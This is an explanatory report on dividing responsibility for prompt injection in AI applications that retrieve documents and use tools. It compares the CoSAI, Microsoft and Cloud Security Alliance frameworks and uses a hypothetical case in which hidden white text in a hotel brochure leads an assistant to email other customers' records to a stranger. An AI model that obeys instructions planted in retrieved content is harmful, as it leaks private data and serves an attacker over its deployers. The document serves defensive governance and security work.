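# Who answers for prompt injection in AI applications that retrieve documents and use tools

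## How text from several parties reaches one model

Prompt injection is a security weakness in applications that use large language models. Such an application combines its own instructions with other text in a single prompt, and the model may follow an instruction in the other text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) traces the problem to a shift from conversations between one user and one AI to conversations that may include content from many sources. More sources mean more parties, who can blame one another after an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, sets out a division of duties in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). According to the framework, the model's maker usually blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model.

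In a hypothetical example, a travel company buys a customer-service assistant from a software firm, which built it on a cloud company's AI platform using a model that another company trained. The assistant searches documents that partner hotels supply, looks up customer records, and sends email through an outside vendor's connector. One hotel's document contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, for any AI system that processes it to find customer records and email them to a certain address. When a customer asks about parking at that hotel, the assistant answers and also emails other customers' records to a stranger.

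The companies in this story have roles found in most such applications. The travel company is the deploying organisation, which puts the application to use for its staff or customers. The software firm is the application developer, which builds the product around the model and connects documents and tools to it. The cloud company is the platform provider, and the company that trained the model is the model developer (CoSAI says "model provider"). Each hotel is a data provider, a party that writes, hosts or supplies content that the application retrieves. Many applications also involve an agent-framework provider, which makes the software that plans steps and runs tools, but here the software firm wrote that software itself.

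CoSAI lists eight roles, which fit the travel example imperfectly. Its typical data provider is a business that aggregates or licenses datasets, which is quite different from a hotel that uploads a brochure. CoSAI also has no separate role for the maker of a single connector. No scheme includes a role for whoever typed the white sentence, and that person has no contract with anyone.

### How the application assembles a prompt

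A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token. All the information the travel assistant has about a customer's question has to reach the model through that sequence.

The software firm writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application gives the model before any user writes. The firm might tell the model to answer politely and discuss only travel. The application also supplies tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and what details a request must contain. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, recommends at least three or four sentences per tool. According to the same page, Anthropic's interface combines the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt into one system prompt, with the definitions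 before the developer's words. If the software firm copies the connector vendor's description of its email tool, the vendor's wording becomes part of the same system prompt as the firm's instructions.

The hotel's document reaches the model less directly, through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. Ahead of time, software splits documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its content, and stores the lists in a database. When a question arrives, the software searches for the chunks that best match it and adds them to the prompt so the model can use them in its answer.

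On Amazon's Bedrock platform, a search returns up to five results by default, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation*. The developer writes a prompt template, and AWS's *promptTemplate* specifies that it must include a variable marking where the search results go. The platform then replaces the variable with the retrieved text and sends the prompt to the model, without anyone at the software firm or the travel company having to read the passage. If the software has extracted plain text, the white type no longer matters, because plain text has no colour.

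Tools add text while the assistant is working. The model cannot look up a record or send an email by itself. It outputs a tool call, which is a request in a set format, and Anthropic instructs developers to run the tool in their own code and return the result in a new message. The application then sends the model the conversation so far, including the result, and the model continues from there. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, lets developers connect outside tools and data without writing a new link for each. But *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that MCP brings external material directly into the model's context, where agents often treat it as authoritative.

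By the time the model answers the parking question, its prompt may hold all of the following.

| Text in the prompt | Kind of input | Who supplied the words |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on tone, topics and refunds | System prompt | Software firm, with policies from the travel company |
| What the record lookup does | Tool description | Software firm |
| What the email tool does | Tool description | Connector vendor |
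| "Is there parking at my hotel?" | User input | Customer |
| Parking details and the white sentence | Retrieved document | Hotel, plus an unknown author |
| Names, bookings, contact details | Tool result | Travel company's database |
| "Message sent" | Tool result | Connector vendor |

OpenAI (2025) published "harmony", the format its gpt-oss models use to combine text from several parties. Software gives each message one of five roles (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), puts special marker tokens around it, joins the messages into one string and converts the string into numbers. The developer message contains what most people call the system prompt, along with the tool descriptions. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to give priority to system messages, then developer, user, assistant and tool messages.

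Retrieved documents have no role of their own. Unless retrieval runs as a tool, the application developer has to choose which role to give the hotel's text. Providers also differ in where they place tool results. OpenAI's format gives them the lowest rank, while Anthropic's interface puts them inside a message with the user role, in a block marked as a tool result.

### Direct and indirect injection

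In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the application's instructions. People did this to Microsoft's New Bing search engine to extract its hidden instructions, which The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists among the early real examples. The attacker is at least a known kind of party, someone who has an account or session and is usually subject to terms of use.

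Indirect prompt injection puts the instruction in content that the model will process for somebody else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it as instructions in external content gaining influence over an application that their source has no legitimate authority to direct. This definition suits questions of responsibility because it is based on authority, which depends on the subject. The travel company wants the assistant to believe the hotel about parking charges, but it never gave the hotel, or anyone writing in the hotel's name, a say over who receives email.

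According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only needs to place content somewhere in the agent's surroundings, such as in a web page, an email, a document or a database record. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) found that about 70% of the instructions they collected from the web were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, such as comments and metadata. The models they tested seldom complied, so finding such text on a page is weak evidence of harm. They list both site owners and outsiders as possible sources, so a data provider may itself have written the instruction in its document.

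Using the term "prompt injection" in a contract without defining it is risky because sources define it differently. OpenAI's explanation defines it as the work of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which leaves out direct injection. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, introduces it as something a user does. A clause that excludes "prompt injection" could therefore apply to the white sentence under OpenAI's definition but not under the essay's.

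### The inherently confusable deputy

The best-known account of why the model mixes up the two kinds of text is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He defines the problem as developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content, then treating the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. Current models enforce no such boundary. A database engine can handle commands and stored values by different mechanisms, but inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in one telling the model to approve the application.

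Developers train models to respect role markers, but a marker is one more token in the sequence, and the model has only learned to give it weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages under different role markers, so that the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still rated the text as user text at 76 to 88%, and as tool output at no more than 20%, so style counted for more than the label. The models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked more often the more strongly the classifiers rated the injected command as user text.

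David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an idea from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short paper about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company kept its billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the output file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The compiler was acting for both the customer and the company, and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using.

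Hardy asks "Who is to blame?" and points out that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. To foresee that, the programmers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The travel assistant has a similar history. A program that only summarises hotel documents does little damage if a document misleads it, but the assistant became dangerous when it gained access to customer records and the ability to send email.

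Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would supply a capability for the debugging output, the compiler would hold another for its statistics, and neither capability would open the billing file. This works because a programmer knows whom each line of code serves. A language model, however, generates a tool call from the whole prompt, with no reliable record of whose words led to it. David C concludes that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection in a language model, and that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

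David C writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Schneier and Raghavan call it unsolvable in one passage, then concede that nobody knows whether a model that receives trusted commands and untrusted inputs through one channel could be immune. Dividing responsibility now requires only the narrower claim that no party can buy a current model and assume it won't follow instructions in the hotel's text.

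### Who could have stopped the leak

CoSAI speaks of two points of responsibility for prompt injection, "including the upstream and downstream data sources", but does not define "upstream" or "downstream". As a working definition, upstream data is content that flows into the prompt, such as the hotel's document. Downstream data includes the data and systems that the model's outputs and tool calls can reach, such as the customer database and the outgoing mail. Customer records are downstream when a tool call requests them and upstream once the lookup returns them to the prompt.

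With that distinction, the leak breaks down into six steps.

1. Someone adds the white sentence to the hotel's document. The hotel could have prevented this by controlling who edits its files, or caught it by checking for text that readers cannot see.
2. The software firm's program indexes the document. The firm could have stripped out invisible text, and the travel company, which decided to accept files from hotels, could have required a check first.
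3. The customer's question matches the chunk, and the application inserts it into the prompt. A platform provider can offer controls here. AWS lets developers filter results by document attributes and attach guardrails, but the software firm has to choose and configure them.
4. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and issues a tool call for customer records. The model developer could have made this less likely through training.
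5. The application's code runs the lookup. The software firm could have limited it to the record of the customer in the conversation. The travel company could have refused to open the whole database to the assistant.
6. The model issues a call to send the records, and the connector sends them. The software firm could have allowed only the address on the customer's file. The connector vendor could have offered that restriction, or a setting that holds each message for a person's approval.

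The customer could not have stopped any of it. The model developer had one chance to, with a defense that was only probabilistic. But the lookup and the email both passed through ordinary code that could have blocked them regardless of the model's output, and David C wants designers to focus most of their effort there.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) lists three things that together make such a leak possible: confidential data in the model's context, the ability to read untrusted content, and the ability to act on the outside world. In the travel example, the hotel supplied only the untrusted content, and the vendor supplied only the means of sending. The software firm combined these with the customer records in a product that the travel company chose to deploy. That is a strong reason to look first at the software firm and the travel company, though it does not excuse a hotel that let strangers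 edit its brochure.

### Responsible, accountable and liable

Here, the responsible party does the work, the accountable party answers for whether it was done, and the liable party must pay or suffer a sanction under law or contract. These terms are almost interchangeable in ordinary speech, and sometimes in the published frameworks.

The software firm is responsible for the limit on the record lookup because its engineers would write it. The travel company might be accountable for deciding which records the assistant may read, and the firm for making sure the limit works. These assignments don't determine who pays if a customer suffers a loss. A court or regulator may hold the travel company liable for a limit that the software firm failed to write, and whether the travel company can recover the money depends on its contract.

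CoSAI's framework calls for exactly one accountable party per activity. CoSAI applies this rule to a case in which an injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider for isolating its customers' systems from one another. The application developer is accountable for guardrails, input validation and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach, and having an incident plan. CoSAI relaxes this rule for the most autonomous agents, where the agent-framework provider and the application developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour.

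CoSAI's case omits the source of the injected text and assigns no responsibility to a data provider or connector vendor. If a travel company copied this division of responsibility into its contracts, they would assign nothing to the hotel or the company that sent the email. The framework leaves liability for losses to regulation, contracts and internal policy, and advises organisations to make sure their contracts with vendors and partners cover consequences and remedies.

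## Assigning each kind of prompt under different hosting arrangements

An appendix to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) framework lists seven kinds of prompt text and names an accountable party for each. Who is accountable depends on how much of the AI system the customer runs itself and how much it buys ready-made. The framework's chatbot case also divides duties among companies, but it doesn't break them down by kind of prompt text.

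### What the customer controls

Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computers, storage and network connections, and installs everything else, including the AI model. For example, a company might download an open model such as Llama or Mistral, run it on rented machines, and set up its own guardrails and monitoring.

Under platform as a service (PaaS), such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure AI services, the provider runs the machines and the software that serves the models. The customer picks the model and builds an application that sends prompts to it, which includes writing the system prompt and connecting documents and tools.

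Under software as a service (SaaS), the customer subscribes to a finished application such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The customer can set options and business rules, decide who gets an account, and choose which of its data the application may read. The supplier assembles the prompt.

CoSAI also describes agent platforms, where the customer selects the tools and sets the limits. Its prompt matrix has no separate column for them. They presumably belong under PaaS, because only that column mentions an agent-framework provider.

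Some duties stay with the customer under every arrangement. In its general guidance on cloud services, Microsoft lists data, devices, accounts and access management.

Each of these terms describes one purchase, and an application usually involves several. The travel company subscribes to a finished assistant, so it is a SaaS customer of the software firm. The software firm is in turn a PaaS customer of the cloud company, because it built the assistant on that company's platform. The hotel's document falls under both contracts when it enters the prompt.

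### The prompt matrix, row by row

The table below gives CoSAI's entries, with the companies from the travel example added to the two arrangements that apply to them. The software firm wrote its own agent software, so it is also the agent-framework provider.

| Text in the prompt | IaaS | PaaS (software firm buys from cloud company) | SaaS (travel company buys from software firm) |
|---|---|---|---|
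| User input | Customer | Customer: software firm | Customer: travel company |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer: software firm | Application developer: software firm |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer: software firm |
| Agent planning prompts | Customer | Agent-framework provider: software firm | Application developer: software firm |
| Tool-calling prompts | Customer | Agent-framework provider: software firm | Application developer: software firm |
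| Multi-step orchestration | Customer | Agent-framework provider: software firm | Application developer: software firm |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer |

CoSAI describes the accountable party as the person or data steward responsible for the "state" of the inputs. It doesn't define "state", which could mean that the text is accurate, that nobody has tampered with it, or that it contains no instructions. A file can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, the hotel's file may be exactly as the hotel's web designer left it and still contain the white sentence.

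The entry for user input is "Customer" in all three columns, but the word refers to a different company in each contract and never to the traveller who types the question. If a traveller attempts a direct injection, the SaaS column makes the travel company accountable for the state of that message. This makes some sense, since the travel company decides who may use the assistant and on what terms, but it cannot inspect a message before the model receives it. The chatbot case makes the application developer accountable for input validation, so the travel company would answer for what people type and the software firm for checking it.

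The system prompt is the easiest row to assign because both columns point to the software firm. But other companies may have written parts of it. The travel company supplied the refund policy, and the connector vendor's description of its email tool may be in the same block of text. CoSAI lists business rules among a SaaS customer's responsibilities, so a refund rule that the travel company enters through a settings page is arguably still the travel company's responsibility after the application copies it into the system prompt.

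Accountability for retrieved documents differs between the two contracts. Under the travel company's contract, the software firm alone is accountable for the hotel's text. Under the software firm's contract with the cloud company, accountability is "Shared". Both entries can be right. The software firm would be fully accountable to the travel company and could then turn to the cloud company for its part. However, CoSAI never says what the cloud company's part is, or even that the cloud company is the other party, so the software firm can't know what it may recover.

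CoSAI doesn't define the next three rows. On an ordinary reading, planning prompts instruct the model to break a task into steps, tool-calling prompts list the available tools and how to request them, and orchestration covers the text that passes between steps or between agents. Under PaaS, the agent-framework provider is accountable for all three. That makes no difference in the travel example, but if the software firm had licensed an agent framework instead, the framework's maker would be accountable under PaaS and the software firm under SaaS.

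The table has no row for tool results, a serious omission for an application that reads email or looks up records. An instruction hidden in a tool result could count as retrieved context, which is "Shared" on a platform, or as part of tool-calling or orchestration, which would make the agent-framework provider accountable. The parties should agree in advance which applies.

CoSAI assigns built-in safety prompts to the model developer under every hosting arrangement, including IaaS. This is odd for a downloaded model, whose developer cannot see or change the prompts a customer sends to it. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI gives IaaS customers "complete responsibility for model safety and security". The two entries are compatible only if "built-in" refers to what the developer shipped with the model and the customer is responsible for everything added later.

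The travel company appears once in its own column, for user input. The hotel and the connector vendor don't appear at all.

### Conflicts within the framework

Marking retrieved context "Shared" breaks CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component, unless retrieved context is several components. The legend for a different CoSAI table supports treating it as several, since it defines "Shared" as both parties having "defined, complementary obligations". The cloud company could then answer for keeping one customer's documents separate from another's, and the software firm for what it puts into the prompt. But CoSAI doesn't divide retrieved text this way, and until the two companies do, each could take "Shared" to mean that the other is checking it.

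The entries for tools conflict more directly. If the software firm had licensed its agent framework, the prompt matrix would make the framework's maker accountable for tool-calling prompts on a platform. But a separate table of application components makes the application developer accountable for "AI Plugins & Data Connections" and gives the framework's maker a supporting role. CoSAI's descriptions of the roles give the framework's maker primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution, with the developer supporting.

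One can reconcile these passages by separating the framework's wording and code, which its maker writes, from the choice of tools, which the developer makes. That works for a simple defect, such as a framework that sends a request to the wrong tool. It works badly for the leak. There, the framework would have run a tool call through a connector the developer chose, after the model read a document the developer indexed, so each company could cite a page of the same framework that names the other.

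The components table also marks the deploying organisation as "Responsible" for application design and plugins, with the developer "Accountable", even though CoSAI's own description of SaaS assigns both to the provider. If "responsible" means doing the work, the travel company would be designing the assistant it bought. The entry might suit an organisation whose own staff connect the tools, but it doesn't suit a subscriber.

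CoSAI makes the model developer accountable for "Content Filtering & Moderation" and the application developer accountable for "Application Safety Systems". A filter that scans hotel documents for hidden instructions could fall under either category.

The table summarising the hosting arrangements does not help resolve any of this. It has a customer entry and a provider entry for each of five layers under four arrangements, and all 20 provider entries are "Provider-managed". Under IaaS, every layer is therefore labelled both "Provider-managed" and "Customer-owned", although according to the legend, the provider supplies no default controls for a customer-owned layer.

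The matrix is still useful despite these problems, because it is one of the few published documents that goes below the level of "the application" to cover particular kinds of text. But CoSAI calls it an example, and the framework is a first version that OASIS classes as outside its standards track, so departing from it doesn't breach a standard. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong*, the Coalition for Secure AI's post announcing the framework, names Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM as contributing companies. All of them sell technology, so a buyer should treat the entries marked "Customer" as an opening position. The post also describes the framework as assigning one "responsible" party to each component, but the framework uses the word "accountable". A contract that uses both words needs to define them.

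### How accountability moves with autonomy

CoSAI also assigns accountability by how much an agent does without a person, using six levels adapted from a standard classification of automated driving.

| Level | What the person does | Who is mainly accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does all the work; the system only provides information | User or deploying organisation |
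| L1 | Starts each individual action | User or deploying organisation |
| L2 | Approves a plan before the agent carries it out | Application developer |
| L3 | Watches while the agent works within guardrails | Application developer |
| L4 | Steps in only for exceptions | Application developer and agent-framework provider |
| L5 | Reviews the work afterwards | Application developer and agent-framework provider |

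The developer must build the approval process at L2 and enforce the guardrails at L3. At L4 and L5, the deploying organisation remains accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and deciding when people intervene. CoSAI advises organisations with L5 agents to get contract clauses from the agent-framework provider that cover decisions across several domains.

When the travel assistant only answered questions from hotel documents, it was L0 and the travel company was mainly accountable. Adding the record lookup and the email tool raised it to L3 if employees watched the conversations, or L4 if they responded only to alerts. Either way, accountability moved to the software firm. The new permissions created the risk, so it is reasonable for the company that connected the tools to answer for more.

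The levels also create a bad incentive, because CoSAI tells organisations to classify their own agents, and an organisation can change an agent's level by changing how it supervises the agent. If travel company employees start every email themselves, the assistant is at L1 and the travel company is accountable. If the company removes that step to save money and only watches, the assistant moves to L3 and the software firm becomes accountable for a risk that its customer increased. CoSAI wants organisations with agents at L3 or above to record the level and review it every quarter. It would be safer to write the level into the contract and require both companies to agree to any change.

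CoSAI's announcement applies the same thinking to an agent that negotiates with a financial firm's suppliers. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's reasoning, the application developer for the guardrails on what the agent may accept, and the financial firm for the business rules and for deciding when a person must be involved. In this example, each company's duties follow from what it can set. The levels alone would have assigned "the agent's behaviour" to two parties without separating what each controls.

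The prompt matrix assigns responsibility by kind of text without considering autonomy levels, which in turn don't distinguish between kinds of text. For the hotel's document in the finished assistant, the software firm is responsible at every level under the matrix, but the travel company is responsible at L0 under the autonomy levels. A reasonable way to combine them is to use the matrix for the text and the levels for the actions that follow from it. Neither determines who pays for a leak, because CoSAI says it does not assign liability.

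### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model divides an application into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer gathers context, connects plugins and data sources, and presents the result to the user. The usage layer covers users and their access rights, devices and training. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, although a provider may offer controls for the customer to configure.

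Microsoft puts the inspection of retrieved text in the application layer. A safety system there examines the content going into the prompt and the exchanges with plugins, data connectors and other AI applications. These checks cover tool results, which CoSAI's matrix leaves out.

The hosting arrangement determines who has to build that safety system. According to its *Artificial Intelligence overview*, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the full application in its SaaS products, including plugin governance and safety systems. Under IaaS and PaaS, the customer does the prompt engineering and is accountable for plugin configurations and application safety systems. This is clearer than "Shared" for the travel assistant, because if the software firm had built it on Azure, the firm would have been responsible for the filter on hotel documents. Amazon also makes customers of its Bedrock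 platform responsible for handling prompt injection.

Microsoft's general cloud guidance is less clear. In it, Microsoft tells customers of AI services that they remain accountable for "managing prompt security" and "mitigating prompt injection risks", with no exception for SaaS. A Copilot customer could read one page as making Microsoft responsible for the safety systems and another as making the customer responsible for the attacks those systems are meant to stop. The most sensible reading of the two together is that Microsoft runs the defenses and the customer limits the damage. Copilot can read only what its user is already allowed to see, so careless file permissions let an attacker steal more through an injected instruction.

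Microsoft's model also has only two parties, "you" and Microsoft. The software firm would be "you", and the travel company would have to work out its position from its contract with the software firm. An application with a chain of three companies needs either one table for each contract or a single table that uses the companies' names.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's schemes

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, hosted one of the earlier attempts at such a division. Manral's *Generative AI* (2023) proposed splitting tasks between an "AI service provider" and an "AI service user", meaning a company that builds applications with the provider's services. Under IaaS, the user does all the prompt filtering and supplies all the context. Under PaaS, the provider may supply some guardrails and some of the context, and the user adds whatever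 is specific to its own customers.

For SaaS, Manral makes the provider responsible for the model and leaves "a lot of the prompt filtering" to the user. But he also writes that SaaS products don't expose the model or the added context to the user, so the user can't filter that context. He presented the proposal as early terminology and invited corrections, and it is now mainly of historical interest. CoSAI cites it among the three-layer models that its own framework extends.

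The Alliance later took a different approach in the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security measures it released in July 2025. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) lists "control applicability and ownership" among the five ways the matrix classifies each measure. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026).

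The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) sorts companies into five roles. In the travel example, the company that trained the model is a model provider, the software firm is an application provider and the travel company is an AI customer. The cloud company is both a cloud service provider, which supplies the underlying infrastructure, and an "orchestrated service provider", which offers platforms that integrate and govern models. As with CoSAI's tables, no role suits the hotel.

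The control closest to this problem is called prompt differentiation. It requires mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), it applies to all four kinds of provider and excludes the AI customer. Each provider has a different share of the work:

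- The application provider tags what the user typed and uses standard templates when passing it on.
- The orchestrated service provider keeps those tags on text that moves between components, under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*.
- The model provider builds markers for user and system text into the model's input, under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*.

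This is more practical than naming one party for "retrieved context", because each company gets a task it can perform and the travel company avoids a duty it could not carry out. The wording of the objective is a weakness, because a provider could do everything on the list and still fail to make the model distinguish "clearly", given what Ye and colleagues found about role markers. A contract should commit a provider to the tagging and testing, but should not promise that the model will always respect the tags.

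Input validation is a separate control. The general instructions cover all input sources, including data feeds, so they would apply to the hotel's files. The part written for application providers mentions user inputs, authentication data and the application's own interfaces, and its example attacks are older ones, such as SQL injection. A software firm that read only its own part could comply without checking any retrieved documents.

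Bregkou compares the matrix with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and lists prompt differentiation among the controls missing from AIUC-1's second-quarter 2026 version, so that certificate alone doesn't show that a vendor separates instructions from data. In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, the Cloud Security Alliance tells customers not to rely solely on their providers' audits, and to assess how the shared responsibility model applies to their own use.

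The schemes compare as follows for the two contracts in the travel example.

| Scheme | What it assigns | Building on a platform | Subscribing to a finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Accountability for kinds of text | Retrieved text is shared; tool-calling prompts go to the agent-framework provider | Both go to the application developer |
| Microsoft | Security tasks, between itself and a customer | Customer configures plugins and builds the safety system | Microsoft governs plugins and runs the safety system |
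| Manral | Security tasks, between two parties | Both supply guardrails and context | Customer does much of the prompt filtering |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Controls, among five roles | Every provider helps mark instructions and data | Same, with no such duty for the AI customer |

For the travel assistant, three of the four would assign most of the work of handling the hotel's text to the software firm. Manral's answer depends on whether the software firm or the travel company counts as the "user".

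### Filling in a table for one application

These tables all need changes before they go into a contract, but a company can use them to draft its own table in four steps.

1. **List the inputs.** Capture a complete prompt from the running application, including tool descriptions and results, and mark where each passage came from. CoSAI's playbook begins with an inventory of AI systems and vendors, and the Cloud Security Alliance asks application providers to list their suppliers, including makers of third-party plugins. Those inventories are useful, but a list of vendors would find the connector company and could easily miss the hotel.

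2. **Name everyone who can change each input.** This includes people who can do so indirectly. The travel company owns its customer database, but travellers may have typed some of the text in it, for instance in a box for special requests. A connector vendor may be able to rewrite its tool description without telling anyone.

3. **Name one owner for each input.** Use company names, since "customer" means different companies in different contracts, and add the job title of a person who can act. The owner must have the power to change, check or block the text. If two names seem right, split the row until each part has one.

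4. **Record the gaps.** Keep a row in the table even when nobody will accept it. CoSAI's template asks for the severity of each gap, the party responsible for closing it, a deadline, and any other parties on whom the work depends.

A first draft for the travel assistant might look like this. The proposed owners are a starting point for negotiation, especially for hotel documents and the email tool.

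| Input | Who can change the words | Proposed owner | Gap to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Software firm; travel company, through its policies | Software firm | Nobody reviews policy text before it goes in |
| Customer's question: access to the chat | Anyone with a session | Travel company | Terms of use don't mention injection |
| Customer's question: checks on the message | Anyone with a session | Software firm | No agreed test of the checks |
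| Hotel document: accepting the file | Hotel staff; anyone who can edit the hotel's files | Travel company | Hotels have no duty to look for hidden text |
| Hotel document: adding it to the prompt | Same people | Software firm | Cloud company's part of "Shared" is undefined |
| Email tool description | Connector vendor | Software firm | Vendor gives no notice of changes |
| Customer records | Travel company staff; travellers, through forms | Travel company | Nobody checks the free-text fields |
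| Email tool result | Connector vendor | Software firm | No contract assigns tool results |
| Built-in safety text | Model developer | Model developer | Software firm can't inspect it |

The table covers only upstream data. The travel company and the software firm need a second, shorter list for downstream data, showing who owns each limit on what the assistant can look up or send.

The companies should review both lists on a regular schedule and whenever someone adds a tool, changes the model or stops approving emails, because those changes make the lists out of date. CoSAI schedules tabletop exercises, in which the parties talk through an imagined incident, for the third month of adopting its framework. The white sentence would make a good first exercise. The companies can trace it from the hotel's file to the stranger's inbox and ask, at each step, whether the person named in the table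 knew about the job and had the access to do it.

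## Deciding who answers for retrieved documents

The draft table for the travel assistant gives the hotel's document two owners: the travel company for accepting the file and the software firm for adding it to the prompt. Each could say it didn't write the white sentence and name someone else who should answer for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) includes a student exercise on whether liability for an agent acting on a poisoned retrieval should fall on the data provider, the retrieval system's provider, the model provider, the deployer, or the supervisor who approved the last step.

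### The author and the host

Whoever typed the white sentence has the weakest excuse. That person could have prevented the leak without effort or expense, and nobody else meant any harm. But the author may be impossible to identify, and contracts among the companies can't bind a stranger. In practice, the companies will turn to the document's host, here the hotel, which may also have written the sentence.

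Site operators wrote most of the planted instructions that researchers have found on the open web. Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, 17.6% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. The counts are minimums, because the search relied on known phrases and the archive misses most pages that require a login.

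Few of these instructions were meant to steal data. Khodayari and Acharya added pages from two other search services and sorted the combined 15,387 instructions by purpose, sometimes assigning more than one purpose to an instruction. They counted 8,894 meant to disrupt AI systems, typically by demanding random numbers, and about 4,100 meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work. They also counted 1,521 that promoted a product, source or person, and only 13 meant to extract data.

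Google scanned the same archive and found a similar mixture of pranks, search promotion and crude experiments, although its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined the technical information that servers send ahead of a page in 217 million responses. It found 7,959 sites that addressed text to AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Some attacks are serious, however. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments.

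Ordinary businesses plant instructions too. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, including a security vendor and businesses in health, finance and legal services. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their pages or in emails. Clicking a button opened the reader's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised as a way to grow traffic.

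Planted text is far more common where authors know that software will judge them. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text meant to influence screening. Over 90% of those hid only skills or experience and gave the model no instructions. Roughly 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained explicit instructions, still a much higher rate than on the open web.

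A hotel that competes for bookings through the travel assistant is more like a job applicant than a random website. It has a reason to hide "recommend this hotel first" in its brochure, but no reason to steal customer records. So the travel company should expect some self-promotion from its partners, and treat an instruction to email records as a sign that an outsider has edited the file.

### What a host could reasonably screen

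A site that publishes thousands of customer reviews can't proofread them all by hand, as a hotel can with one brochure, so it needs software to check for hidden text. Zhang and colleagues show that software can do this cheaply. Their faster detector first applies simple rules to each file, looking for type smaller than 4 points, text whose colour nearly matches the background, and passages that leave almost no visible mark on the page. It then sends only the suspicious excerpts, from about 2% of files, to a language model, which judges whether someone hid them on purpose.

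The detector took 1.35 seconds per résumé and cost about $0.0001 in model charges. The researchers estimate that 86% of its alarms were correct. Many of the false alarms came from decorative text and watermark fragments. The colour rule checks for white type on a white page, so a similar check would probably have caught the hotel's sentence.

General-purpose detectors did much worse on a test set of 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. One caught seven of the 100 and another caught five. A third caught 87, but it flagged nearly every résumé, so fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. The comparison favours the researchers' own method, because they picked the 100 from files that both of their detectors had already flagged. It also puts tools that look for commands at a disadvantage, since most of the hidden text contained none. Even so, a host that installs a general-purpose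 detector may get very little protection from it.

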